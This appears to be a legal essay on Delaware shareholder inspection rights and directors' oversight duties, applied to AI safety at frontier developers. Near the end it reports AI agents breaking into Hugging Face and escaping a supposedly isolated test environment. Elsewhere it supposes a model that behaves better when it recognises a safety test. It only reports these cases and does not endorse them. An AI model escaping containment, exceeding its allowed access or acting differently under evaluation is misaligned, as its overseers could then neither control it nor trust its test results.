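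Inspection rights seem to have had little to do with the departures from Delaware. Musk's quarrel was over his pay. Kahan and Rock trace the pressure on Delaware to companies with two classes of shares, whose controllers can credibly threaten to move and want powers that traditional corporate law can't easily accommodate. Macey (2025), who is much more critical of the courts, also attributes the departures to rulings that angered controlling shareholders. In *Emerging Threats to Delaware's Dominance*, Macey (2026) considers the state's position more in doubt than at any time in memory. But even a real threat of departures wouldn't show that narrower inspection rights were needed to prevent them.

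Inspections are indirectly connected to the dispute over controllers, because they supply evidence for suits against controllers and other insiders. Critics of the amendments therefore see the limits on inspections as protection for the people who were threatening to leave. Macey answers that the minority shareholders whom the disputed rulings were supposed to help saw no benefit in them and opposed the rulings when they had the chance. But his evidence is about the rulings on controllers, and it gives little reason to think that shareholders wanted to see fewer documents.

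The sale of Fresh Market, a grocery chain, shows what an inspection could add. The private equity firm Apollo bought the company in a deal that included its founder, Ray Berry. A shareholder demanded records, the company refused, and she got them by going to court. They included a November 2015 email between Berry's lawyers and the company's, which showed that Berry had already reached an agreement with Apollo, contrary to what he had told the board. Shareholders hadn't learned of this before they tendered their shares. The Court of Chancery dismissed her suit over the sale anyway, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed in 2018. Cox and colleagues think the defendants would almost certainly have won without the emails, the kind of record that the 2025 amendments made much harder to get.

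## The view that shareholder suits protect investors and not the public

The Fresh Market shareholder sued over the sale of her own investment, but people who want to know what a board understands about AI risk are usually worried about users, bystanders or the public at large. A derivative suit asserts the company's claim, so a judge considers harm to the public mainly to the extent that it also harmed the company. Bubb and Cohen find that viable oversight claims are heavily concentrated where a company's legal duties and its own interests coincide. If they are right, these suits will reveal little about dangers that a company can profitably impose on other people.

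### McRitchie's claim against Meta

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder well known for submitting shareholder proposals, tried to get around this limit by redefining whom directors serve. According to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024), he had support from The Shareholder Commons, a non-profit that wants diversified investors to restrain companies whose conduct hurts the rest of the market. Laster (2024) dismissed the case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, for the Delaware Court of Chancery.

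McRitchie started from the standard rule that directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders. He argued that sensible stockholders spread their money over many companies, so their returns depend much less on any one company than on the whole market, which over time follows the economy. He concluded that directors should run the company in whatever way is best for the economy. If Delaware law didn't already require this, McRitchie wanted the court to change it, at least for companies big enough to affect the whole economy.

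Meta was a good example for this argument. Institutions held 75% of its publicly traded shares, and the law requires many of them to diversify. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, had about $67.6 billion in Meta stock and controlled a majority of the votes, and even outside directors had to own at least $750,000 worth. McRitchie called this a conflict of interest because people with so much money in Meta gain when it beats the market, even by damaging other companies.

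McRitchie's account of the damage came from news reports based on a whistleblower's leak. Meta's researchers had reported that increased Instagram use worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Internal memos described a change to Facebook's algorithm that raised engagement and made the site angrier, and Zuckerberg allegedly refused fixes that would have reduced engagement. McRitchie also complained that Meta's risk management dealt with matters like community safety and human rights only where they threatened Meta itself. He presented part of this as an oversight claim, alleging that the board had no system for monitoring the harm Meta did to its shareholders' other investments and had ignored press reports that were red flags.

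### Why the court dismissed it

Meta agreed that it was run for the benefit of its shareholders as owners of Meta, and said Delaware law required this. Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta* quotes Meta's objection that McRitchie was using the case "to broadcast his theories".

Laster agreed with Meta that directors' duty is to increase the long-term value of the one company to which shareholders have entrusted capital, and that directors take on no responsibility for whatever else those shareholders own. He traced this understanding to the early nineteenth century and found that Delaware Supreme Court precedents rest on it, so he had no power to depart from it. McRitchie had cited three Delaware cases in support of his position, but Laster read one of them, the 1986 takeover ruling *Revlon*, as squarely supporting Meta.

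He also doubted that the change would do much good, drawing on an earlier article by Kahan and Rock. They point out that companies can help an investor's portfolio in ways that hurt the public. For example, someone who owns shares in every competitor in an industry may gain if the companies all produce less and raise prices, while customers lose. Kahan and Rock also ask why people who can't agree on solutions to social problems as voters would do better as shareholders.

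Laster thought McRitchie's strongest argument was about externalities, which are effects on other people that a business doesn't have to pay for. His example is a factory that chooses a cheaper, dirtier process. The owners keep all the extra profit and feel only a small part of the pollution. Laster accepted that this was a serious concern, but he thought regulation was the way to deal with it and called state corporate law "the wrong tool for the job". Delaware has around a million people and can't force anyone to incorporate there, so if it tried to regulate externalities for the whole country, the companies that objected would leave.

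Companies that like McRitchie's idea can write it into their charters, and Laster drafted sample clauses. They can also become public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against other interests. But a founder who controls a company and benefits from the existing rule has little reason to do either.

Laster's ruling does not mean he thought Meta was harmless. He rejected Meta's argument that its rising share price rebutted the complaint, since McRitchie's point was that Meta had raised its share price at the economy's expense. The suit could have gone ahead if McRitchie had been right about whom directors serve, but he was wrong, so the case ended without a trial of what Meta's directors knew.

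### A release that pays the company and costs everyone else

A large AI accident could produce the same gap on a bigger scale. A developer worth $100 billion might have to choose between releasing a new model now and spending six months on more safety tests. Releasing now would earn it an extra $5 billion. Without those tests, the model would have a 1% chance of causing an accident that wipes out the company and does a further $1 trillion of uncompensated harm to outsiders. These numbers are invented, and they leave out any benefit to customers from getting the model sooner.

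| | Company | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing now | +$5 billion | 0 | +$5 billion |
| Expected cost of an accident (1% chance) | −$1 billion | −$10 billion | −$11 billion |
| Expected result | +$4 billion | −$10 billion | −$6 billion |

The release is a good bet for the company but a bad one for society. Suppose a shareholder brings a derivative suit over the decision. In the 99% of cases with no accident, the company is $5 billion richer and has no loss to recover. If there is an accident, the company has lost $100 billion, but the directors can reply that they took a calculated business risk. Delaware courts normally leave such decisions to directors who have informed themselves and broken no law. The $1 trillion does not count as a loss to the company in either case. The victims could sue for their own injuries, but by then the company would have nothing left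 to pay them.

The documents that would most alarm the public might also be the directors' best defence. Minutes showing that the board discussed the 1% estimate and weighed it against the $5 billion would be evidence that it properly considered the risk to the company.

McRitchie's rule would only partly fix this. An investor who owns 1% of every listed company, including the developer, would have a $40 million share of the developer's expected gain. If half of the $1 trillion fell on other listed companies, her expected loss on those shares would be $50 million, so directors serving her would delay the release. If only a fifth did, her expected loss would be $20 million, and she would still expect a net gain. Deaths, injuries and damage to public institutions would affect her portfolio only if they lowered share prices.

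### Obedience to law

An important exception is that directors may not knowingly have their company break the law, however profitable that would be. In a 2011 ruling about Massey Energy, a coal company, Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Laster relied on the same principle in the Meta case and rejected the idea, associated with some economically minded scholars, that managers may treat a fine as the price of doing something illegal.

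Pollman (2019), in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience*, uses this principle to explain what oversight suits are for. She argues that the duties to obey the law and to monitor compliance with it exist to protect society. If they existed only to protect shareholders, directors could lawfully choose a profitable violation. Judges in these cases ask whether the directors intended to break the law or consciously disregarded their duty to monitor. In other disputes about directors' decisions, judges defer to the directors' business judgment or ask whether the company got a fair deal.

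On Pollman's account, directors' duty to the company also serves the public interest when a statute requires the company to address a danger to outsiders. If a statute had required the imaginary developer to finish its safety tests, directors who knew this and released the model without finishing them would have been disloyal to the company, and the $4 billion expected profit would not excuse them. The reach of an oversight suit therefore depends a great deal on what other laws require.

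Pollman thinks shareholders can't be counted on to police illegality. She describes the duty of good faith as a safety valve for extreme cases, with regulators and other enforcers handling the rest. The General Motors case shows how much this duty leaves out. The company sold cars with faulty ignition switches that led to deaths and serious injuries, and some of its engineers and other employees had known about the defect for years. Shareholders sued the directors, but the Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2015 because GM had a system for reporting risks to the board. The judge accepted that the directors might have overseen risk badly but held that this didn't amount to bad faith.

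Other scholars disagree about how far the law serves the public. Ann Lipton, whom Bubb and Cohen discuss, argues that oversight law has very little to do with protecting shareholders, because judges can't ask whether a violation was profitable for shareholders. Bubb and Cohen think the law serves both shareholders and the public, and that each purpose limits the other. When a board has no system for monitoring some legal risk, judges usually infer bad faith only if that risk was central to the company's business. In the McDonald's case, which involved sexual harassment, the judge counted employees' safety as central partly because employees' work affects the company's value.

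That reasoning doesn't cover violations that hurt outsiders but matter little to the business. It may also reward boards for staying uninformed. As Bubb and Cohen point out, a board that sets up a reporting channel for a minor legal risk may receive warnings that it can't consciously disregard. If the board never sets one up, a plaintiff usually has too little evidence to show bad faith.

### Replies to this view

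Defenders of shareholder suits can say that the gap between protecting investors and protecting the public is smaller than it looks, because companies that cause disasters usually suffer for them. Laster argues similarly that directors who let their company become a "pariah" can't create lasting value for its shareholders, so they can and should consider its effects on society. Blue Bell and Boeing are examples, since their fatal failures also cost them enormous amounts of money.

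This reply works less well for a catastrophe. In the invented example, the accident destroys the company, yet the early release is still profitable in expectation because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Waiting is better for the company only if the chance of an accident is above 5%. Once the harm to outsiders is included, waiting is better at anything above about 0.45%. A board that faithfully serves its shareholders would release early if the chance were between those two figures. The gap widens as the potential harm grows relative to the company's value.

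Another reply is that many shareholders, most obviously public pension funds, care about the public, or at least about the whole economy. McRitchie cited articles by two law professors, Jeffrey Gordon and Jack Coffee, who think diversified investors should use their votes and other rights to benefit their whole portfolios. Both think the law gives directors enough discretion to go along, though neither argues that directors have to. Investors who want more caution can therefore press for it, but at a company like Meta they can't outvote the founder. Meta's board opposed four proposals about these kinds of harm in 2022.

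If such an investor sues on the company's behalf, it still has to describe the problem as a wrong to the company. The retirement system for Los Angeles city employees did this in a suit over alleged sexual misconduct by agents of eXp Realty, including claims that the company's founder had covered up reports of drugging and assault. Chancellor McCormick reasoned in her 2026 ruling that "human resources are company resources", so misusing them for selfish purposes was disloyal to the company. Weeks earlier, Vice Chancellor Will of the same court had dismissed a suit over a director's harassment of employees as a matter for employment law. Bubb and Cohen think the underlying disagreement is about when corporate law should reinforce duties owed to third parties. A plaintiff with public aims may succeed, but the outcome can depend on whether the judge will treat harm to other people as harm to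 the company.

The most relevant reply for anyone studying AI risk is that a document is informative whatever the reason for requesting it. The first Boeing case was about the company's losses, but the public learned from it about the board's attention to safety. A slide shown to an AI developer's board that listed a 1% chance of catastrophe would be just as useful to a regulator or a journalist if it surfaced in a dispute about the share price.

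That seems right, so the gap matters less for learning about boards than for compensating victims. But the company's interests still influence which documents people look for. Plaintiffs' lawyers have the most reason to investigate when a company has lost a lot of money and its directors may have broken the law or ignored it. They have much less reason to request records about a lawful, profitable release whose risks fall on other people, even if the board's papers describe those risks in detail.

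## Whether directors' duty of oversight covers AI safety

Delaware courts can hold directors personally liable for knowingly letting their company break the law, but almost never for misjudging a business risk, even if the mistake ruins the company. A shareholder therefore has little to sue over when a company lawfully and profitably releases an AI system that endangers other people. Until recently, few binding rules addressed the dangers of advanced AI, so nearly every board decision about safety counted as a business risk. New statutes have since made some of those decisions matters of legal compliance.

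### Citigroup's mortgage losses

Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, home loans to risky borrowers, in the financial crisis that began in 2007. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to monitor the danger, but Chancellor William Chandler dismissed almost all of the case in February 2009. According to Perkins Coie's *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009), he reasoned that oversight duties don't make directors personally liable for failing to predict the future, and that a company must take risks to make money for its shareholders.

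Directors must obey the law, so a judge can ask whether they did. Deciding afterwards how many mortgages a bank should have held is much harder, because any holding that lost money looks reckless.

Lawyers disagreed about how much of the duty to oversee business risk survived. Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit* reads the ruling as barring personal liability for failing to monitor ordinary business risks, unless the directors acted in bad faith. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009) says Chandler was the first to acknowledge a duty to oversee business risk, but made it even harder to enforce than the ordinary duty of oversight. Two years later, in a case about Goldman Sachs, the same court said it had never definitively decided whether the duty exists.

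### The cybersecurity cases

Cybersecurity is probably the closest precedent for AI safety. It is technical, a failure can cripple a company, and much of the official guidance on it is voluntary.

The hotel group Marriott bought its rival Starwood in September 2016 and later found that hackers had got into Starwood's guest records. In February 2017 managers had told Marriott's board that Starwood's standards didn't require compliance with the payment card industry's security rules. A shareholder called this a red flag that the board had ignored. Vice Chancellor Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2021, for reasons that would also trouble a plaintiff in an AI case:

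- The card companies impose their security rules by contract, so a company that ignores them hasn't necessarily broken any law.
- The complaint listed consumer protection and privacy laws without showing that the directors knew Marriott was violating any of them.
- Britain's data protection regulator had fined Marriott £18.4 million, but nothing in the complaint suggested that the directors had knowingly allowed the violation.

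Marriott's board also received regular reports on cybersecurity, and managers had told it that they were fixing the problems. Will wrote that corporate governance must evolve as the law on cybersecurity develops, but that the growing danger doesn't make an oversight claim easier to plead.

SolarWinds had a much weaker record. The company sells software that manages other organisations' computer systems. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which affected up to 18,000 clients, including the Pentagon. SolarWinds' share price fell by almost 40%. The full board never discussed cybersecurity between the company's stock market listing in October 2018 and the discovery of the attack in December 2020. One board committee heard a single briefing, in February 2019, and a further discussion listed on its calendar never took place.

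In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery agreed that cybersecurity was mission-critical for a company like SolarWinds but still dismissed the suit. SolarWinds had broken no law requiring particular security measures, because the federal guidance on cybersecurity covered disclosure and the stock exchange's guide was not binding. Two committees were responsible for cybersecurity and one had been briefed on it, which was enough of a reporting system to defeat an inference of bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

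Both judges also gave weight to the fact that outside criminals had caused the harm. Glasscock doubted that the link between the board's conduct and a crime by strangers was close enough for liability. An AI developer could use this argument if hackers stole its model, and perhaps if a customer used the model to attack someone. The argument would be much weaker if the model itself did something harmful that nobody had asked for. That would be closer to the Blue Bell and first Boeing cases, in which the company's own product killed people.

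### Clovis and the binding trial rules

Clovis Oncology had no drug on the market and depended on one experimental lung cancer drug. Its clinical trial rules allowed it to count only confirmed responses to the drug, but managers also counted unconfirmed ones, which made the drug look more effective. According to the complaint, the directors received reports that revealed this and did nothing. In 2019 Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights let the claim proceed on the theory that the directors had ignored red flags.

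Slights distinguished the risks of a company's business plan from its compliance with binding law, including regulators' requirements. Staking the company on one drug was a business risk, so shareholders couldn't have sued the directors merely because the drug failed. Misreporting the results of a regulated trial was a matter of legal compliance. An AI developer's directors would be in a similar position if they knew managers were giving a regulator flattering versions of safety test results that the law required the company to report accurately.

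### Which AI laws could support a claim

In the United States, it isn't in itself illegal to train a more capable model or to release one whose behaviour its developers can't fully predict. The recent AI statutes mostly require developers to write down how they will manage severe risks, follow those plans, and report what goes wrong. A Delaware plaintiff can rely on the law of another state or country, as the Marriott shareholder tried to do with European privacy law.

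| Law | In force from | Duties most likely to support an oversight claim |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | 2 August 2025 for new models, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |

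Illinois' SB 315 could support a claim on the same terms. The plaintiff would have to name a mandatory provision and show that it already bound the developer when the directors failed to act.

SB 53 probably helps plaintiffs most, because it legally requires large developers to keep their own safety promises. Suppose a developer's framework says it will test every major model for help with biological weapons before release. Managers then tell the board that they skipped the test to meet a launch date, and the board does nothing. Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, this would have resembled Marriott's failure to meet the card industry's rules. Since then, the directors would be ignoring a known violation of California law, which is much closer to Clovis.

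SB 53 also requires large developers to let employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and to share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director who receives such a report will find it hard to deny having been warned.

The statute is a limited basis for a suit. Developers write their own frameworks, and a vague one is hard to violate. A developer may also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a frontier developer. The company would therefore have little to recover unless the violation also led to a costly accident or drove away customers.

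The European duties are broader but less definite. The duty to report serious incidents is fairly specific, but companies and regulators can disagree about how far a developer must reduce a systemic risk. The European Commission's code of practice for these models is voluntary, so breaching it would probably not by itself break the law.

### When the law is unclear

The Delaware Court of Chancery recently gave directors considerable discretion when the law is disputed. Illumina, a biotechnology company, completed its purchase of a cancer-detection business despite a European Commission order barring it from doing so. The Commission fined it about €432 million and made it sell the business, but Europe's highest court later decided that the Commission had no jurisdiction. Shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had knowingly broken the law. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses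 Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026) reports that Vice Chancellor Paul Fioravanti dismissed the suit on 30 October 2026. He found there was no valid European law to break. The directors had also taken extensive legal advice and believed that the Commission lacked jurisdiction, so he treated their decision to close the deal as a business judgment about an uncertain regulatory risk.

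An AI developer's directors could use the same defence if their lawyers advised that a new statute was invalid or did not apply to a particular model. The defence would work less well against a plain deadline, which is the kind of rule a Mondaq article on the second Boeing ruling calls a "black-and-white" legal obligation. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours is close to that, once everyone agrees that a reportable incident has happened.

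A regulator can also create clear duties for a single company. Facebook had promised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in a consent order to protect users' privacy, and shareholders alleged that the directors let it break that promise. The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023) reports that Laster let both fiduciary duty claims proceed in May 2023. He said the complaint described directors who were "on notice of the law breaking", according to SecurityWeek. Carliss Chatman told Bloomberg Law that the FTC's $5 billion fine may have been crucial to the suit's survival. The parties settled in 2025, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify, as DLA Piper (2025) notes. A similar order against an AI developer could give its shareholders a firmer basis for a suit than a general statute does.

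### Whether a business risk could ever be enough

Laster came closer to the question of pure business risk in another case about Meta. Several investment funds alleged that its directors had long known that human traffickers and child sexual abusers were using Facebook and Instagram, but had set up no board-level oversight of the problem. The complaint, which the Rhode Island Treasury (2023) published, sets out federal and Delaware trafficking laws at length, presumably to present the case as one about legal compliance. But the people who most obviously broke these laws were Meta's users.

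ABC News' *Meta attorneys ask judge to dismiss shareholder suit* describes the hearing in March 2024. Meta's lawyer argued that the company had suffered no "corporate trauma", the serious harm that an oversight claim requires. The plaintiffs cited falls in the share price, legal costs and damage to Meta's reputation. They also said the company's documents suggested the board had discussed the subject little, if at all. Laster noted that lawyers were still debating whether oversight duties extend to business risks. If any business risk could trigger them, he said, "not dealing with a massive child porn problem might be a good one".

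He didn't turn this remark into a holding. *Chancery Pauses Meta Suit While Calif., Texas Cases Continue* (Montgomery, 2024) reports that the court paused the suit that June until damages suits in California and Texas were resolved. *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal* (Berg, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after Meta had agreed to a $17 billion settlement with state enforcers, another shareholder sued over harm to young users. A settlement that large will make it harder for Meta to argue that the company wasn't harmed.

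Delaware's definition of bad faith leaves some room for a claim even when no law was broken. In the Disney case, the Delaware Supreme Court described three kinds of bad faith: acting for some purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, and deliberately ignoring a known duty to act. Only one of these requires intent to break the law. In the SolarWinds case, Glasscock acknowledged that he could imagine liability for business risk in an extreme case, though no Delaware court had yet imposed it.

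In an extreme case, a board might know that an AI model is likely to cause a disaster that would destroy the company, and refuse to hear more about it. A board that hears the evidence and accepts the risk is in a much safer legal position.

### Whether AI safety is mission-critical

No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026). That is probably still true. The later rulings on Boeing and Illumina concerned an aircraft accident and a merger. A pending suit against Roblox over child safety on its gaming platform may show how judges treat dangerous software. Rutz (2026) reports in *Roblox Brass Seek Exit From Insider Trading, Child Safety Suit* that the directors asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that the board had consistently monitored safety.

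The case for calling AI safety mission-critical at a frontier developer is fairly strong. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and Clovis depended on one drug. A developer such as Anthropic also depends on its models, and a catastrophic failure could end its business. Glasscock's reasons for calling cybersecurity mission-critical also fit AI agents, because customers give the agents access to their computer systems, much as SolarWinds' customers gave it access to theirs. The argument is weaker for Alphabet or Amazon, which have large businesses that don't depend on frontier models.

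Pierluigi Matera, a corporate law professor, argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that boards need reporting systems suited to AI once it becomes critical to a company's compliance or operations, though he thinks the legal standard stays the same. He mainly discusses companies that use AI to watch for problems such as money laundering. He also argues that evidence that a monitoring system doesn't work can itself be a red flag, which applies directly to AI developers. If researchers told a board that a model behaved better when it recognised a safety test, the directors would have reason to doubt the favourable test results they had already seen.

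Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) adds that AI regulation is too fractured to give directors a reliable baseline. In areas such as audit committees, a board can follow a list of requirements and be fairly confident that nobody will call its oversight an utter failure. The firm concludes that for AI, directors must rely on general principles of good governance. But the same lack of rules helps directors in court, because the plaintiff has fewer violations to point to.

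SolarWinds is the best evidence for the other side, because its directors won even though the judge called the risk mission-critical and the full board had never discussed it. Boards also have wide discretion over how they monitor a risk, and Citigroup protects them if they understand a danger and accept it for profit. A developer's directors could argue that every release carries some risk, that delay has drawbacks too, and that shareholders invested knowing this.

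These arguments can both be right, because they concern different parts of a board's job. If AI safety is mission-critical, directors must make a good-faith effort to find out about it. As long as no binding rule forbids the release, they can usually decide how to respond to what they learn. Oversight law therefore puts more pressure on a frontier developer's board to ask for safety information than to act cautiously on it.

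### Officers, who know more than directors

Much of what a developer knows about safety may never reach its board. Researchers run the tests, and the executives above them decide which results to pass on. Under the 2023 McDonald's decision, shareholders can sue those executives for failures of oversight. Shareholders in that case sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information in their own areas and report serious warnings upward, though the plaintiff must still show that the officer acted in bad faith.

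Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, calls this extension of the duty to officers debated, but thinks it matters especially for AI because officers in charge of technology or risk often work closer to the systems than the board does. In his account, these officers must pass on credible warnings but don't have to guarantee that the technology works. An AI developer's head of safety who deliberately hid an alarming test result could therefore breach this duty even if the directors had heard nothing and done nothing wrong.

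A shareholder would still struggle to bring that suit, because it too requires demand futility, meaning that asking the board to sue would be futile. Directors who never saw the test result face little risk of liability, so they can normally decide whether the company should sue. The less an officer tells the board, the harder it becomes for a shareholder to sue that officer without the board's consent. The main exception is a founder or chief executive on whom at least half the directors depend.

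## Whether shareholders can ask before a disaster has happened

Board papers are the best evidence of whether an officer's warning reached the directors, but a shareholder needs a proper purpose to see them. Section 220 defines this as a purpose reasonably related to the person's interest as a stockholder. Delaware's courts have accepted many purposes, such as valuing shares, checking whether a director is fit for office, and testing whether the company's public statements were proper. Shareholders who want to know how a board handled a danger usually say they are investigating possible wrongdoing, which requires a credible basis for suspecting it. The law doesn't require an accident first, but the evidence for a credible basis seldom appears without one.

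### Why suspicion is not enough

In *Seinfeld v. Verizon Communications, Inc.* (Holland, 2006), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a shareholder, Frank Seinfeld, inspect Verizon's records. He thought the company had overpaid its three top executives, who by his calculation had received $205 million over three years. But he admitted under oath that he had no facts to show mismanagement and that his figure might be wrong.

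Seinfeld's lawyers made an argument that applies well to AI developers. They said that a shareholder who already had evidence would simply sue, and that an outsider without "a whistle blower, or a video cassette" has only suspicions. They asked for a limited inspection based on reasonable beliefs and logic drawn from public documents. The justices ordered extra briefs on whether a lower standard could work, but kept the existing one. Holland reasoned that inspections cost the company money, and that past some point more information costs shareholders more than it is worth. He called the credible-basis test "the lowest possible burden of proof". A shareholder can meet it with documents, testimony or logic that fall well short of proving wrongdoing.

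Holland also denied that the test was an insurmountable barrier. Verizon had pointed out that courts had found a credible basis entirely lacking in only one earlier demand to investigate wrongdoing. That is weak evidence, because people with only a suspicion seldom pay a lawyer to go to court, so the count leaves out everyone the rule deters.

### Wrongdoing that nobody could sue over

In May 2019, two benefit funds asked for the records of AmerisourceBergen, one of the largest opioid distributors in the United States. By then, two congressional investigations had found that the company broke federal law on monitoring suspicious orders, and federal prosecutors in ten states and the attorneys general of 41 states had subpoenaed or sued it. The company replied that the funds had to show wrongdoing they could sue over, and that a clause in its charter and the time limit for suing would both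 block such a suit.

In *AmerisourceBergen Corporation v. Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund* (Traynor 2020), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a shareholder needs a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing but doesn't have to show that a suit over it would succeed. The shareholder also doesn't have to say whether they will use the documents to sue, talk to the directors, propose a resolution or try to replace the board. A judge may refuse the request if the shareholder wants only to sue and a purely procedural obstacle, such as an expired time limit, would certainly defeat the suit.

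The lack of "corporate trauma", which Meta's lawyer raised in the trafficking suit, is a defence on the merits. Under Traynor's reasoning, a company therefore probably can't refuse an inspection just because nothing bad has happened to it yet.

A shareholder may still need some sign that the problem involved the directors. In 2016 a Pfizer shareholder suspected that the company had broken accounting rules by not disclosing a tax liability, and presented an expert who said Pfizer could have calculated it. The Court of Chancery refused the inspection, partly because the shareholder had offered no evidence about the board's reporting system or any red flags it had ignored. Traynor disapproved of other reasoning in that case but did not disapprove of this finding.

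Even after a disaster, shareholders can't always get an inspection. Another drug company, AbbVie, paid a $1.635 billion break-up fee when it abandoned a merger after the US Treasury changed its reading of a tax law. Shareholders said the risk had been so obvious that the directors must have done wrong by agreeing to the deal. The courts refused the inspection, and all five justices who heard the appeal saw no credible basis to suspect even carelessness.

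### Leaks and anonymous sources

Much of the evidence will be second-hand if it has to come from outside the boardroom. In 2017 and 2018 cryptocurrency miners bought large numbers of the chips that Nvidia made for video games, and Nvidia's executives assured investors that they could manage the swings in demand. When the executives turned out to be wrong, the share price fell 28.5% in a few days. Shareholders asked for records and narrowed their request using a federal complaint in which an unnamed former employee described warning senior managers at a meeting in March 2017.

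*NVIDIA Corporation v. City of Westland Police and Fire Retirement System* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2022) upheld the finding that the shareholders had a credible basis, and held that shareholders may use hearsay (statements by people who don't testify) if it is reliable enough. But these shareholders had relied on their own letters and written answers to prove their purpose, and decided late not to call a witness. Nvidia therefore had no chance to question anyone about their purpose, and the court reversed on that issue. Reed Smith (2022) advises that shareholders who plan to rely on hearsay must tell the company early enough for it to respond.

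The Paramount case went further. Shari Redstone controlled Paramount, the film and television company, through a holding company called National Amusements. Newspapers reported, often citing unnamed insiders, that she had blocked a sale of Paramount in favour of selling the holding company. Rhode Island's public pension fund asked for records on 5 April 2024. A magistrate in the Court of Chancery ruled against the fund, but Vice Chancellor Laster ruled for it in January 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed Laster's decision in March 2026.

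All five justices accepted the anonymously sourced articles. Laster had written that such articles will generally be reliable enough if the publication is reputable. Traynor (2026), in *Paramount Global v. State of Rhode Island Office of the General Treasurer*, said the majority would have been uneasy if Laster had relied on that reasoning alone. But Laster had also considered the number of articles (47), how specific they were, who wrote them, and whether Paramount's own filings confirmed them. Traynor added that another judge could reasonably have reached the opposite result. One leaked story about an AI developer would therefore be much weaker evidence than Rhode Island's.

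This case is useful to anyone worried about a future accident because the fund wrote to Paramount before there was any agreement to sell, three months before the company announced the merger. Paramount replied that no wrongdoing could have happened yet. Laster rejected the argument that the request was premature, and the appeal didn't cover that point. According to Potter Anderson's *State of Rhode Island Office of the General Treasurer v. Paramount Global*, Laster also held that a demand needn't set out a specific legal theory. Still, the newspapers had described apparent misconduct already under way, which is different from a danger that might one day cause harm.

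The Delaware Supreme Court split three to two over whether shareholders can use evidence that appears after they make a demand. Normally a shareholder may use only what they knew at the time of the demand. The majority let judges make exceptions in unusual circumstances, if the later evidence is important and using it isn't unfair to the company. The majority found nothing in the statute that forbids this, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Rules in Section 220* (2026). The two dissenters wanted a complete ban, to discourage shareholders from going to court too early. A shareholder who sends an AI developer a demand with little evidence, hoping that an accident will supply the rest, is therefore taking a risk, though they could send a new demand after the accident.

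Both rulings applied the statute as it stood before the 2025 amendments, which require good faith and a reasonably specific description of the purpose. Holmes and colleagues, who advise companies, think the requirement to state a proper purpose is still easy to meet.

### Why requests usually follow a disaster

After a crash or a recall, inspectors, prosecutors and reporters produce evidence that a shareholder can cite. If a board ignores a warning and no disaster follows, outsiders may never hear of it. Lawyers also have less reason to pursue a near miss, because their pay usually depends on winning a later suit and the company has little or no loss to sue over.

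A regulator can accuse a company before any disaster has happened, and the accusation can support an inspection demand without a verdict. In 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court found a credible basis to investigate Amazon because antitrust cases against it had advanced beyond untested allegations. AmerisourceBergen's shareholders also relied on unresolved investigations and lawsuits, but the company had already spent over $1 billion on them. Neither case involved a disaster that was narrowly avoided.

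Vaguer concerns from officials count for much less. In a 2013 case about Walmart, a shareholder cited two members of Congress who had suggested there were "issues" in its management, along with stock passages from a company filing about misconduct that can occur in international business. The judge thought this evidence was too weak to justify even the discovery the shareholder wanted for the inspection case.

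### The AI incidents of 2026

Several AI developers have recently published the kind of information that shareholders normally have to wait for. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* recounts the main events. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own systems and found that its agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. Google and Meta made similar disclosures. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI that came to light within two months.

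The Delaware rulings suggest roughly this order, with the strongest evidence first:

| Evidence | What helps the shareholder | What helps the company |
|---|---|---|
| An official finding, or an investigation or lawsuit that has advanced beyond untested allegations | Courts accepted this kind of evidence against AmerisourceBergen and Amazon | It may say nothing about the directors |
| A second incident like one the company already knew about | The first was a warning, so the shareholder can ask what the board did next | The two may have had different causes |
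| OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face | OpenAI can hardly call its own account unreliable, and the agents broke into an outside organisation | It doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in or ignored a warning |
| Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's disclosures about their tests | These are also the companies' own accounts | Anthropic found its problem by looking for it, which suggests that some controls worked |
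| Public warnings by current or former staff | They know the company from inside | Most are opinions about risk in general |
| System cards, in which developers publish a model's test results, and risk warnings to investors | They can describe dangerous behaviour in detail | They mostly describe controlled tests or things that might happen |

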